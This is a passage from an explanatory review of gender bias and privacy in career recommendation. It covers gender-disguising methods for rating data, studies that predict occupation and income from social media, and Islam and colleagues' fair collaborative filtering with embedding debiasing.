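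BlurM(or)e removes the obvious spikes, but a classifier can still detect the alteration. Strucks trained one to distinguish real records from altered ones, and it was right 99.5% of the time for BlurMe and 97.7% for BlurM(or)e. The same test on two halves of the real data gave 68%. After a second round of changes designed to make the altered records look real, the existing detector did no better than guessing. Once retrained on the new records, it was again right at least 96% of the time. These figures measure detection of altered records, not of gender, but they show that a disguise built against one classifier can fail against another. Strucks then proposed another variant, BlurMeBetter, intended to keep the records realistic.

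### Choosing films that suit the person

Slokom and colleagues developed PerBlur, which adds films that the person might plausibly have rated. It ranks films by how many people with similar tastes have rated them, then keeps only those among the 50 most typical of the other gender. It stops adding a film once its number of ratings has doubled. An optional step removes the films most typical of the person's own gender.

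The researchers tested it on MovieLens, Flixster and listening records from the music site Last.fm.

| Dataset | AUC before | After adding items | After adding and removing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.87 | 0.59 (5% added) | 0.53 (2% added) |
| Flixster | 0.87 | 0.57 (10% added) | 0.48 (2% added) |
| Last.fm | 0.77 | 0.49 (5% added) | 0.53 (1% added) |

Adding films alone left some information about gender in the MovieLens data, where the AUC of 0.59 is close to what Strucks obtained from five random ratings. Without the limit of 50 films, PerBlur added films that suited the person but were only weakly linked to gender, and the classifier did as well as on the original data.

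Recommendation quality fell only slightly, if at all. The researchers measured it with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when films the person actually chose appear near the top of the list. On MovieLens, the score was 0.163 before PerBlur and 0.164 after, compared with 0.154 for BlurMe. Adding the removal step lowered it to 0.153.

Hiding gender doesn't automatically make recommendations equally good for women and men, which is what fairness means in this study. On MovieLens, recommendations were already worse for women, with an nDCG of 0.148 against 0.170 for men, and PerBlur widened the gap slightly, to 0.144 against 0.172. On Flixster, PerBlur narrowed the gap a little but made recommendations slightly worse for both groups.

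The result on diversity is the most relevant to career prediction. The researchers measured the share of correct recommendations that were among the 50 films most typical of the user's own gender. On MovieLens, adding films to disguise users' gender greatly weakened gender inference but left the recommendations about as stereotyped as before. The share went from 0.83% to 0.77% for women and from 1.27% to 1.29% for men. When the disguise also removed the films that made the recommendations stereotyped, the share fell from 0.82% to 0.51% for women and from 1.28% to 0.73% for men.

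### A predictor trained on the altered data

The tests of BlurMe, BlurM(or)e and PerBlur all used gender classifiers trained on unaltered data. They therefore model an attacker who obtains a leaked dataset and doesn't know it has been disguised. They don't show what happens if an attacker retrains the classifier on disguised records from people whose gender is known. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014) offers a stronger defence, a protocol under which no inference algorithm can do better than guessing. That guarantee holds only if the ratings follow the matrix factorisation model that the protocol assumes.

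Retraining matters even more for career prediction, because a career predictor trained on altered records learns whatever new patterns the alteration creates. In the earlier nursing example, 60% of 1,000 women and 10% of 1,000 men like a page that predicts nursing only through gender. A method for disguising gender could add the page to every man's record, much as BlurMe's greedy strategy does, or add it to the records of randomly chosen men until 60% of all the men have it.

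| Records | Predictor trained on | Average predicted chance of nursing, women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered records | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Page added for every man | Unaltered records | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Page added for every man | Altered records | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Page added for 500 more men | Altered records | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Adding the page to every man's data makes the old predictor treat men as typical women, so it still stereotypes them. After retraining, the predictor can identify everyone without the page as a woman, and the original gap almost returns. The gap disappears only when the page is equally common among women and men. With thousands of pages, a designer would also have to equalise combinations of pages, since two pages can each be equally common among women and men while the pair is more common in one group.

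Choosing which films to add also requires knowing each person's gender, so the disguise can't be used for people who haven't stated theirs, and it has no obvious version for non-binary people. It can also make useful information less reliable. If a page of nursing revision notes is more common among women, equalising it would add the page to the profiles of men with no interest in nursing, making it a poorer predictor of career for everyone.

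Protecting the input does not necessarily protect the output either. Slokom (2024), in *Towards Purpose-Aware Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Predictive Applications*, and the 2026 study of recommendation lists both found that these lists can reveal users' personal attributes. Barthold (2023), in *Privacy Leaks in Recommender Lists*, replaced some of the recommended films and found that larger changes did not always hide gender better. A list of suggested careers could reveal gender in the same way if the suggestions follow the existing division of jobs between men and women.

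Altering people's likes or ratings could hide their gender from someone who obtains the leaked data and runs an ordinary gender classifier on it. It could also reduce stereotyped career recommendations if it removed or equalised the traces that link gender to jobs, but a lower score for gender inference is not evidence that it has done so. A designer who controls the career predictor can instead leave the records unchanged, remove gender from the embeddings, and then check which careers the predictor recommends.

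## Predicting occupation and income from social media

Researchers have studied how online behaviour reveals gender far more than how it reveals occupation or income. Hinds and Joinson's 2018 review found 241 studies that inferred gender, 22 that inferred occupation and 13 that inferred income. A series of annual competitions produced 105 of the gender studies, but even without those, gender studies outnumber occupation studies by about six to one. The main studies seldom report how much online traces reveal about work among women alone or among men alone, which is the important figure for career prediction.

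### Personality scores from tweets

In *Social media-predicted personality traits and values can help match people*, Kern, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) proposed matching people to jobs by personality. They found 1.5 million English-speaking Twitter users whose profiles gave one of 15,000 official US job titles, and collected each user's latest 200 tweets. They had enough text to analyse 128,279 of these users, in 3,513 occupations.

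IBM's Watson Personality Insights, a commercial service, turned each user's tweets into ten scores. Five were for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability), and five were for values such as tradition, helping others and achieving success. Each score is a percentile, so a user with 0.65 for extraversion scored higher than 65% of a reference population. IBM estimated that the scores differed from questionnaire results by an average of 12% for the traits and 11% for the values.

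To map the occupations, the researchers took the 1,227 that had at least 50 users and gave each a profile made up of its members' median scores. They measured how far apart two occupations were with the ordinary formula for distance, extended to ten dimensions:

distance = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u₁₀ − v₁₀)²)

Here u₁ to u₁₀ are one occupation's scores and v₁ to v₁₀ are the other's. A program then picked 20 central occupations and assigned every other occupation to the nearest one. Many of the resulting clusters matched the official classification, for example by placing software and science jobs close together. Others mixed jobs from different official categories. Nurse managers were grouped with campaigners and box office managers rather than with medical jobs, which Kern and colleagues attribute to shared demands such as dealing with many people and coping with periods of high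 stress.

The researchers also tested how well the scores identify one person's job, which a map of typical scores does not show. They chose ten occupations with many users: teacher, school principal, superintendent, software engineer, data scientist, athletics director, executive chef, campaigner, agent and manufacturer. They sampled 955 people from each, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. All five classifiers they trained were right more than 70% of the time.

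That result is strong, but it covers only ten of 3,513 occupations, and most of the ten are very different from one another. The classifier often confused the similar ones, such as school principals with superintendents, and data scientists with software engineers. A choice among thousands of occupations would include many such pairs, so accuracy would presumably be much lower.

Kern and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for women and men, or compare their classifier with one that uses only gender. But gender alone could not have produced the result. The best strategy for a gender-only classifier would be to predict one job for every woman and another for every man. With ten equally large groups, it would be right at most 20% of the time, and only if one job employed no men and another no women. With the US proportions for schoolteachers (79% women) and software developers (80%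 men), it would be right about 16% of the time. Most of the accuracy must come from something else, although gender could still have changed many individual predictions.

Personality may not account for the rest. Anni, Vainik and Mõttus (2024), in *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations*, analysed detailed questionnaires from 68,540 people. After they controlled for age and gender, occupation explained 2% to 7% of the variation in the Big Five traits. Ratings of 19,989 people by someone who knew them gave the same range. Occupation explained more of the variation in some narrower traits, but at most 12%.

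These differences look too small to identify someone's job 70% of the time. If occupation explained 7% of the variation in each of five unrelated, normally distributed traits, a classifier choosing among ten typical jobs would be right only about a quarter of the time. Kern and colleagues also used values, and their ten jobs may be unusually distinct. But Watson calculates its scores from people's words, so tweets about lessons or software could also make teachers' and engineers' scores distinctive, whatever their personalities.

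### Posts that give the job away

Other studies predict a person's job directly from their words. *What the Language You Tweet Says About Your Occupation* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) linked the Twitter and LinkedIn accounts of 9,800 people and used the skills their contacts had endorsed to group them into eight job categories, including marketing, designer and office clerk. A classifier distinguished the members of each category from an equal number of other people with an average F-score of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

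Much of this success came from people tweeting about their work. The 200 terms most characteristic of software engineers were all technical. These engineers used words such as "girl" and "her" unusually rarely, which may reflect the shortage of women in the job more than the work itself. Hu and colleagues found their users by searching for 1,000 popular male and 1,000 popular female first names, so they could have looked into this, but they report no results by gender.

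Language models can now make such predictions without special training. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) gave several models 50 tweets from each of 383 verified Twitter users. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, did best, with 78% correct across 18 broad job groups and 62% across 38 narrower ones. One user it classified correctly had tweeted that they were a certified emergency manager. The researchers do not break the results down by gender, and acknowledge that choosing verified users may favour public-facing accounts.

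People who state their occupation online are also a minority. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion of ChatGPT, researchers checked the profiles of 200 randomly chosen Twitter users and could identify an occupation for only 66. Kern and colleagues drew their sample entirely from people who name their job. If women and men in the same occupation are not equally likely to name it, Kern and colleagues' profile of that occupation will be skewed towards one gender.

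Pappas and Mihalcea (2016), in *Predicting the Industry of Users on Social Media*, came closer to measuring what gender contributes. They predicted which of 14 industries each of 22,880 American bloggers worked in, and tested several kinds of information separately.

| What the classifier was given | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (technology, the largest group, for everyone) | 18.9% |
| Gender, city and state | 19.9% |
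| Interests listed in the profile | 28.7% |
| Self-introduction in the profile | 40.6% |
| Blog posts | 53.4% |
| Occupation stated in the profile | 56.6% |

Gender and location together added only one percentage point to accuracy, but gender could still affect the predictions, because accuracy counts only the single best guess. If technology is the most likely industry for both women and men, knowing someone's gender never changes that guess, even if women are three times as likely as men to work in fashion. But it could easily change a list of three suggestions. A career recommender can therefore recommend different careers to women and men even if gender barely improves its accuracy.

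Pappas and Mihalcea also found that fashion bloggers used the most positive emotional words and technology bloggers the fewest. When they ranked the industries separately for women and for men, the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation above 0.81. The difference between industries is therefore not just a difference between women and men. They did not repeat this comparison for their predictions.

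### Income from likes and status updates

Matz and colleagues controlled for gender, but only together with age and ethnicity. They recruited 7,180 American Facebook users through a survey company in early 2015. After excluding people who failed an attention check, shared a Facebook ID with another entry or had too little data, they had 2,623 participants, 60% of them women. Participants reported their 2014 income and shared an average of 822 page likes and 18,377 words of status updates.

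The method resembles the one Kosinski and colleagues used to infer gender. SVD compressed each person's likes to 300 numbers and their words and phrases to 700. A linear regression then predicted the logarithm of income, with a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported income for people not in the training data.

| Other information in the model | No Facebook data | With likes | With likes and status updates |
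|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Gender, age and ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Typical income in the person's zip code | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Industry | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Education | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| All of the above | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| All of the above and personality | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in income that the model explains. Gender, age and ethnicity explained under 3%, and adding the Facebook data raised the share to about 18%, a gain of 16 percentage points. The gain was 10 points over education alone and about 6 over all the other information combined. Facebook data therefore contain information about income beyond what gender provides.

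Likes alone also help predict income beyond what gender, age and ethnicity reveal. Adding them to a model that already had those three doubled the correlation from 0.16 to 0.32. But likes added nothing once the model also had education, industry and zip code. They seem to predict income mainly by indicating what people studied, what industry they work in and where they live. Gender can still affect the predictions indirectly, because women and men are unevenly distributed across industries.

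A small share of the variation can also correspond to a sizeable gap between groups. In a sample that is 60% women, a correlation of 0.16 would mean a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between women and men if it came entirely from gender. Matz and colleagues do not report whether their model predicted lower incomes for women than for men who earned the same, which would matter most to the people it was used on.

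An employer who estimated applicants' current pay could carry an existing pay gap over into a new job. Matz and colleagues note that this is why several US cities barred hiring managers in 2017 from asking about past pay, and an employer could use a Facebook-based estimate to get around such a ban. They considered their model too imprecise for salary negotiations but accurate enough for targeted advertising. They also suggested that a company could estimate applicants' economic background, withhold the estimate from the hiring manager, and use it to check its hiring system for bias.

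Some of the language patterns that predict income seem to depend on the platform or the sample. In the Facebook data, people with high incomes wrote more about holidays and the future, and people with low incomes expressed more negative feelings. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of ways to measure poverty from data, also links future-oriented language to higher income, but it cites research in which social media users with higher incomes expressed more fear and anger. Matz and colleagues also criticise earlier work on Twitter for giving each person the average income for their job title. A model trained on such data learns to recognise occupations but cannot learn to predict which of two accountants earns more.

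The advertisements that Facebook shows people reveal much less about their income. In the Australian study by Chen and colleagues, a language model picked the correct one of twelve income brackets for only 9% of people, no better than always picking the most common bracket. It identified employment status, such as full-time or part-time, correctly 62% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing full-time.

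### From describing job-holders to advising job-seekers

Kern and colleagues wanted their map to help new graduates, unemployed people and those unhappy in their work. An adviser could use text that people had already written instead of giving them a long questionnaire. The map could also suggest jobs they would not have considered, including new ones for people whose occupations are disappearing. For example, it could show a nurse manager that campaigners have similar profiles, which a list of medical jobs would not. The researchers cite a study of 8,458 workers in which people whose jobs fitted their personalities earned up to 10% more. They also find it reassuring that when the classifier predicted the wrong job, that job tended to require similar skills to the right one.

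These are good reasons to want such a tool, but the data show only who holds each job now. Kern and colleagues report that just 20% to 30% of workers worldwide feel engaged in their work. Unless Twitter users are very unusual, many of the people whose scores define a job's profile are not engaged in that job. Resembling them does not show that someone would enjoy the work or be good at it.

The researchers examined success within one occupation by comparing 621 software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The most productive and most followed developers were high in openness and low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion, while less prominent developers were similar to the full sample of Twitter users. A profile of all developers therefore describes the successful ones poorly. The differences also do not show that personality caused the developers' success.

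Another problem is that all these people were already in their jobs when they were measured. Anni and colleagues describe three ways in which personality and occupation can become linked: people choose jobs, employers choose people, and jobs may change the people who do them. To separate these effects, Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, followed German workers from 2005 to 2017. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, and those who differed most from others in their occupation were more likely to leave. People who stayed in similar occupations also became more alike.

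A young person may therefore lack a trait that is common in a job only because they have not yet done the job. A profile of current workers also excludes people who left. It omits a woman who liked engineering but left because her colleagues treated her badly, just as it omits someone who left because they found the work dull.

Matching people to jobs by personality can also reproduce the gender division in jobs, even when the trait has nothing to do with the work. In a hypothetical example, women average 60 on an agreeableness scale and men average 50, but within each gender agreeableness is unrelated to occupation. Workers in a job that is 80% men will then average 52, and those in a job that is 80% women will average 58.

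| | Distance from the job that is 80% men | Distance from the job that is 80% women |
|---|---|---|
| Average woman (60) | 8 | 2 |
| Average man (50) | 2 | 8 |

A system that recommends the nearest profile would recommend the job that mostly employs women to the average woman, and the other job to the average man. Comparing each person with the average for their own gender would remove the effect in this example, because neither job's members would then differ from the average. Anni and colleagues made this kind of adjustment, but Kern and colleagues do not describe one for their map.

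Researchers have nevertheless offered such matches to the public. In *Personality profiles of hundreds of professions published in new study*, the University of Tartu announced an app, based on the work by Anni and colleagues, that shows people which occupations match their personality. The announcement also says that journalists often have neurotic qualities, which may well be accurate but is not a reason for an anxious person to become a journalist.

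One alternative is to build the profiles without using job-holders. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* (2026), language models rated the interests and personality traits associated with 1,636 Chinese occupations. For most of these, the models also had ratings of similar jobs from O*NET, a US database of occupations. This method avoids copying the traits of job-holders, but the models may have learned stereotypes about those people from their training text.

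None of these prediction studies tested career matching directly, which would require following people who took up a suggested job and comparing their satisfaction, performance and length of stay with those of similar people who did not. The predictions would probably also be less accurate for the young people who most need advice, since school-leavers have no posts about work for a classifier to recognise. School-leavers do have likes and interests, but these gave weaker predictions than written posts in both the blog and the Facebook study, and likes also predict gender well.

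## A recommender of jobs and college majors trained on likes and ratings

Islam and colleagues trained systems to recommend college majors from Facebook likes and occupations from film ratings. They wanted a recommender without gender bias, and for comparison they built several without correcting for bias. These models show what a recommender learns when its designer ignores gender.

### The people and their careers

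The Facebook data came from myPersonality and the film data from MovieLens 1M.

| | Facebook | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| People with likes or ratings | 29,081 | 6,040 |
| Pages or films | 42,169 | 3,416 |
| Likes or ratings | 5,389,541 | 999,611 |
| People with a known major or occupation | 13,362 | 4,920 |
| Women among them | 62% | 28% |
| Different majors or occupations | 169 | 17 |

The researchers recorded only whether a person had rated a film, not how many stars they gave it. They also dropped pages with fewer than five likes and films with fewer than five ratings.

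MovieLens users chose their occupation from 21 options, which *Learning with linear mixed model for group recommendation systems* (2022) lists. Islam and colleagues excluded users who were schoolchildren, retired, unemployed or had not specified an occupation. The 17 remaining options are broad, and some are not careers in the usual sense, such as "homemaker", "self-employed" and "college/grad student", which is the largest group. The Facebook majors are closer to what a counsellor might suggest.

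The film data are also old, from users who joined MovieLens in 2000. GroupLens has kept the *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) unchanged as a benchmark, so a model trained on it learns how occupations and film tastes were related about 25 years ago.

### A neural network in place of multiplication

Matrix factorisation scores a career for a person by multiplying the person's embedding with the career's. Each number in the person's embedding therefore raises or lowers that career's score at a fixed rate, whatever the other numbers are. Suppose one number tracks interest in art, another tracks interest in engineering, and architecture suits only people with both interests. Matrix factorisation can only add the two interests, so someone with a very strong interest in art and none in engineering may score as high as someone with a moderate interest in both.

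Neural collaborative filtering replaces the multiplication with a neural network, which can learn that the combination matters. The version that Islam and colleagues used calculates a score in three steps:

1. It looks up 128 numbers for the person and 128 for the item, and joins them into one list of 256.
2. It passes the list through four layers of 256, 64, 32 and 16 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative.
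3. It takes a weighted sum of the last 16 outputs and converts it into a score between 0 and 1, with the same logistic function that Kosinski and colleagues used to infer gender.

Training sets the embeddings and the weights together. For every like in the data, the program also draws five items that the person has not liked and treats them as 0s. It then adjusts its numbers to reduce the total of

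loss = −[y × ln(score) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − score)]

where y is 1 for a real like and 0 for a sampled item. A page that the person liked adds 0.11 to the loss if its score is 0.9, but 2.30 if its score is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

### Learning from likes before learning careers

The simplest way to include careers is to add each major to the matrix as another column and train on everything at once. But people have many likes and only one major. After Islam and colleagues set some people's majors aside for testing and tuning, the Facebook training data had roughly 800 likes for every recorded major, so almost all of the training goes toward predicting likes. The program also has, on average, fewer than 40 students per major to learn from.

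With so few examples, a large network can overfit, meaning it memorises coincidences in the training data. If a rare major has five students in the data and all five happen to be women who like the same band, the network may learn to suggest that major to other women who like the band.

Pre-training splits the work into two stages. In the first stage, the network learns only from likes, which gives every person an embedding and sets the network's weights. The researchers tested this stage by mixing one page each person had liked with 100 random pages they had not. The network ranked the liked page in the top ten 72% of the time, compared with 61% for matrix factorisation. On films the two methods were about equal, at 54% and 55%.

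In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the program gives each major a new embedding of random numbers. It then trains these embeddings and the network's weights on people who listed their majors, while keeping each person's embedding fixed. This prevents it from memorising a student's major by adjusting that student's embedding. The program can also score majors for people who never listed one, because it has already learned their embeddings from their likes.

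However, those embeddings also keep information about gender from the likes or ratings. *EXTRACT* (2023), a study of bias in embeddings, used a simple classifier to predict MovieLens users' gender from their embeddings with 73% accuracy, but their occupation with only 59%, where guessing would give 50%. A career model that uses embeddings like these therefore gets clearer information about gender than about occupation.

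### Hit rate and ε

Islam and colleagues measured accuracy with the hit rate at K, the share of people whose actual major or occupation is among the model's first K suggestions. A history student whose list has history in seventh place counts as a hit at 10 and a miss at 5. They tested the models on 40% of the Facebook users with a known major (about 5,300 people) and 30% of the MovieLens users with a known occupation (about 1,500).

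For MovieLens, the models ranked all 17 occupations, so the hit rate at 5 for a random order would be 5/17, or 0.29. For Facebook, they ranked each person's actual major against 100 others drawn at random, so the hit rate at 10 for a random order would be 10/101, or about 0.10. This sampling makes the test easier because it leaves out about 40% of the competing majors. Ranking in the first 10 of 101 is equivalent to ranking in roughly the first 16 of all 169.

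To measure the gender gap, they used differential fairness, written ε. For a single career it is, in essence,

ε = | ln(average score for men ÷ average score for women) |

If a model gives computer science an average score of 0.06 for men and 0.03 for women, the ratio is 2 and ε is ln 2, or 0.69. Swapping the two groups gives the same value, and equal averages give 0. The full definition also compares the chances of not getting the career, here 0.94 and 0.97, in the same way and uses the larger of the two results. It adds a small constant to each group's total to prevent an enormous ratio when one group has almost no chance of a career.

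The researchers averaged ε over all the majors or occupations. In this average, a major that the model almost never suggests counts as much as psychology. The measure is also based on scores, not on the lists that people would see. If a career came fifth for every man and sixth for every woman, its ε could be close to 0, even though a list of five would show it only to men.

### Computer science for men and nursing for women

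To show what the scores mean in practice, Islam and colleagues gave each person in the test group one suggestion and counted how often each suggestion came up. The table lists the suggestions from the neural network trained on everything at once, most frequent first.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Majors (Facebook) | Philosophy, psychology, computer science, biochemistry, business administration, political science, business management, medicine, law, finance | Psychology, nursing, sociology, graphic design, business marketing, elementary education, cosmetology, accounting, physical therapy, music |
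| Occupations (MovieLens) | Sales or marketing, academic or educator, executive or managerial, doctor or health care, student | Customer service, academic or educator, artist, writer, student |

Psychology is the only major on both lists. Computer science, law and finance are on the men's list, while nursing, elementary education and cosmetology are on the women's. The occupations also differ in status, since executive posts and medicine appear only for men and customer service only for women. A young woman who relied on this model might get less ambitious suggestions than a young man. This harm is hypothetical, because nobody received the suggestions.

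The lists rank the suggestions but give no numbers, so they don't show whether computer science was the first suggestion for twice as many men as women or for twenty times as many. A major missing from one list may have ranked eleventh. Some entries are also hard to explain as stereotypes. Customer service was the most frequent suggestion for women, but only 112 of the 4,920 MovieLens users worked in it. Even if all 112 were women, they would be 8% of the women in the data. The network may have learned an accidental link from a few people.

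These lists also come from the weaker of the two neural models. Islam and colleagues printed them beside lists from their corrected model, but not from the stronger model, the pre-trained network without corrections, so it is unclear how stereotyped that model's suggestions would have been.

### More accurate models with smaller gender gaps

The pre-trained network did better on both measures. The table also includes the other uncorrected models and two simple strategies for comparison. A lower ε means a smaller gender gap.

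| Model | Facebook, hit rate at 10 | Facebook, mean ε | MovieLens, hit rate at 5 | MovieLens, mean ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, everything at once | 0.402 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.244 |
| Neural network, pre-trained | 0.559 | 0.376 | 0.667 | 0.188 |
| Matrix factorisation, everything at once | 0.267 | 0.661 | 0.622 | 0.130 |
| Matrix factorisation, pre-trained | 0.372 | 0.875 | 0.548 | 0.285 |
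| Neural classifier without embeddings | 0.379 | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.131 | 1.173 | 0.225 | 0.852 |
| Random order | 0.10 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Commonest occupations for everyone | – | – | 0.58 | 0 |

On Facebook, pre-training the network raised the hit rate by about 16 percentage points and cut ε from 0.785 to 0.376. The ratio between the average scores for men and women therefore fell from about 2.2 to about 1.5. For comparison, women are 62% of the Facebook users with a major, so a major that one gender chooses at 2.2 times the rate of the other would have 78% or 43% women. At 1.5 times the rate, it would have 71% or 53%. On MovieLens, the ratio fell less, from about 1.28 to about 1.21.

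Islam and colleagues attribute the lower ε to reduced overfitting. That would explain why the least accurate models in the table tend to have the largest gender gaps. On MovieLens, ε rises with almost every drop in hit rate, and the pattern on Facebook is similar but looser. If stereotypes helped predict people's actual careers, one would expect the most accurate models to rely on them most.

But pre-training doesn't always reduce gender bias. With matrix factorisation, it increased ε on both datasets, and on MovieLens it also lowered the hit rate. The researchers suggest this is because matrix factorisation has too few numbers left to adjust in the second stage. On MovieLens, plain matrix factorisation trained on everything at once had a smaller gap than the pre-trained network (0.130 against 0.188), but its hit rate was 4.5 points lower.

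Islam and colleagues report hit rates only for women and men combined. Because 72% of the MovieLens users with a known occupation are men, a model could reach a good overall rate on that dataset while serving women poorly.

### A list of the commonest occupations does nearly as well

A random order is a weak baseline because some occupations are much more common than others. A recommender with no information about its users could give everyone the same list, with the most common occupations first. Islam and colleagues did not include this comparison, but it is easy to calculate for MovieLens from *python大作业*, a data analysis exercise posted online that prints the number of users in each occupation. Removing the four excluded groups leaves 4,920 people, the same number as in the study.

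| Occupation | People | Running share of the 4,920 |
|---|---|---|
| College or graduate student | 759 | 15% |
| Executive or managerial | 679 | 29% |
| Academic or educator | 528 | 40% |
| Technician or engineer | 502 | 50% |
| Programmer | 388 | 58% |
| Sales or marketing | 302 | 64% |
| Writer | 281 | 70% |

A fixed list that names the first five for everyone should have a hit rate at 5 of about 0.58. The network trained on everything at once, which produced the stereotyped lists, scored 0.570. It treated women and men differently, yet did no better than the fixed list, which ignores people's film tastes and would treat women and men alike. With seven suggestions, the network did a little better than the fixed list, at 0.762 compared with 0.70. The neural classifier without embeddings scored well below the fixed list, and Bayesian matrix factorisation did worse than a random order.

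The pre-trained network scored 0.667 with five suggestions and 0.825 with seven, about 9 and 13 percentage points above the fixed list, so film tastes carry some information about occupation. The network also tended to place the right occupation higher. On nDCG, which rewards hits near the top of the list, it scored 0.484 for the first five places, while the fixed list would get about 0.37. Gender seems to explain little of this advantage, since the corrections Islam and colleagues later applied barely changed the hit rate.

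Other work on MovieLens also suggests that film data only weakly predicts occupation. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, the best method used recommended films and most users' rating histories to infer occupation with 21.4% accuracy across all 21 options, compared with 12.6% for calling everyone a student. With only the lists of recommended films and other users' occupations, the best result was 12.8%. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) left occupation out of its tests because earlier experiments had failed to infer it correctly, unlike gender and age. It attributes this failure to the difficulty simple classifiers have with 21 categories.

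The Facebook result looks much stronger, at 0.559 compared with 0.10 for chance, but some of that difference must come from the popularity of certain majors. Drawing the 100 competitors at random fills the list mostly with uncommon majors, so a model can score well just by ranking common ones first. If half of all students were in the 16 most common majors, giving every student the same list, ranked by popularity, would score about 0.50. Islam and colleagues do not give the number of students in each major, so readers can't calculate the real figure. Likes may well reveal a person's field of study better than films reveal an occupation, but we can't tell from this test how much better.

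### Whether the models amplify bias

Islam and colleagues argue that overfitting often amplifies the bias in the data and that pre-training the network reduced this amplification. But they don't report an ε for the data to compare with the models' values. An earlier version of the paper, *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2020), explains that a designer could aim for the dataset's own ε instead of 0, which would treat the existing gap as legitimate and penalise only an increase. It doesn't report the dataset's ε either.

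For MovieLens, by contrast, a rough calculation suggests that the network's scores differed less by gender, on average, than people's actual occupations did. Islam and colleagues report that 97% of homemakers in the data are women. There are 92 homemakers, so about 89 are women and 3 are men, or 6.5% of all the women in the data and 0.08% of the men. The ratio is nearly 80, which gives an ε of about 4.3. Averaged over 17 occupations, homemakers alone contribute about 0.26, more than the 0.244 average for the network trained on everything at once. The small constant in the full definition would lower the figure somewhat, but the other 16 occupations would add to it.

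The Facebook data allow only a partial comparison. Women are 27% of the computer science students but 62% of everyone with a major, so men are about 4.4 times as likely as women to study computer science, which gives an ε of about 1.5. That is nearly twice the mean ε of the network trained on everything at once. But other majors may be much more balanced, so the mean ε for all 169 majors could be lower than the network's.

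A smaller average gap in scores doesn't rule out amplification in the suggestions, as the nursing example showed. The scores also aren't direct estimates of how many people have each career, because training with only five sampled 0s per career pushes them upwards. This can shrink the ratio between women's and men's scores for the most common majors.

The researchers also report a second measure, absolute unfairness, which does compare predictions with the data. For each career, it is the difference between the size of the error in women's average score and the size of the error in men's, whether the scores are too high or too low. Pre-training the network lowered it from 0.039 to 0.027 on Facebook and from 0.026 to 0.022 on MovieLens. The measure can be 0 even when a model amplifies a gap. If 8% of men and 2% of women study a subject, and a model's average scores are 10% for men and 0% for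 women, both errors are 2 points and the measure is 0, although the gap has grown from 6 points to 10.

A direct test would compare the shares of women and men who get each career as their first suggestion with the shares who actually have that career. Islam and colleagues counted first suggestions to make their lists of frequent suggestions, but published only the order of the careers, without the counts.

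## Removing gender from the career recommender

Islam and colleagues made two corrections to their pre-trained network and called the result neural fair collaborative filtering (NFCF). They removed information about gender from people's embeddings before the network learned to recommend careers, and during that training they penalised it for scoring careers differently for women and men. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, the network could not treat women and men differently, whatever majors it learned from, but the removal is incomplete, so the penalty is still useful.

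### Subtracting the gender direction

An embedding of two numbers is a point on a map, and an embedding of 128 numbers is a point in a space with 128 dimensions. If women and men tend to lie in different parts of that space, the line from the average man to the average woman gives a rough direction for gender. The method finds this direction and removes each person's position along it:

1. Average the embeddings of all the women, and separately those of all the men.
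2. Subtract the men's average from the women's, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the gender direction, v.
3. Multiply each person's embedding p by v, entry by entry, and add the products. This gives the person's position along the direction, written p · v.
4. Subtract that component: p′ = p − (p · v) v.

Suppose the average woman is at (4, 3) and the average man at (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average woman's position along v is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, so subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84) moves her to (1.12, −0.84). The average man's position along v is 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2, so subtracting −0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.12, −0.16) moves him to the same point.

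The idea comes from research on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, where researchers derived the direction from gendered first names. A recommender has no such names, so Islam and colleagues used the averages. Once the program has the direction, it can apply step 4 to someone whose gender is unknown, whereas the disguises for film ratings require each person's gender.

### Equal averages can still reveal gender

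The projection makes the averages equal, but women and men may still be spread differently around them. In the example, everyone now lies on a single line, and both averages are at 1.4. Suppose all the women are close to 1.4, while half the men are close to 0.4 and half to 2.4. A logistic regression trained to infer gender from this position would learn nothing, because its estimate can only rise or fall steadily along the line. But anyone who measures the distance from 1.4 can tell the women and men apart perfectly.

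A neural network can measure that distance with two units, one that responds to values above 1.4 and one that responds to values below it. The network in NFCF has 256 units in its first layer, so it could relearn gender this way if gender helped it predict majors. The projection also removes only one direction out of 128. Islam and colleagues show that the two averages became more similar, but they do not report whether a classifier could still infer gender from the projected embeddings.

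### A penalty on the gender gap

The second correction changes what the network minimises while it learns careers:

loss + λ × max(0, mean ε − target)

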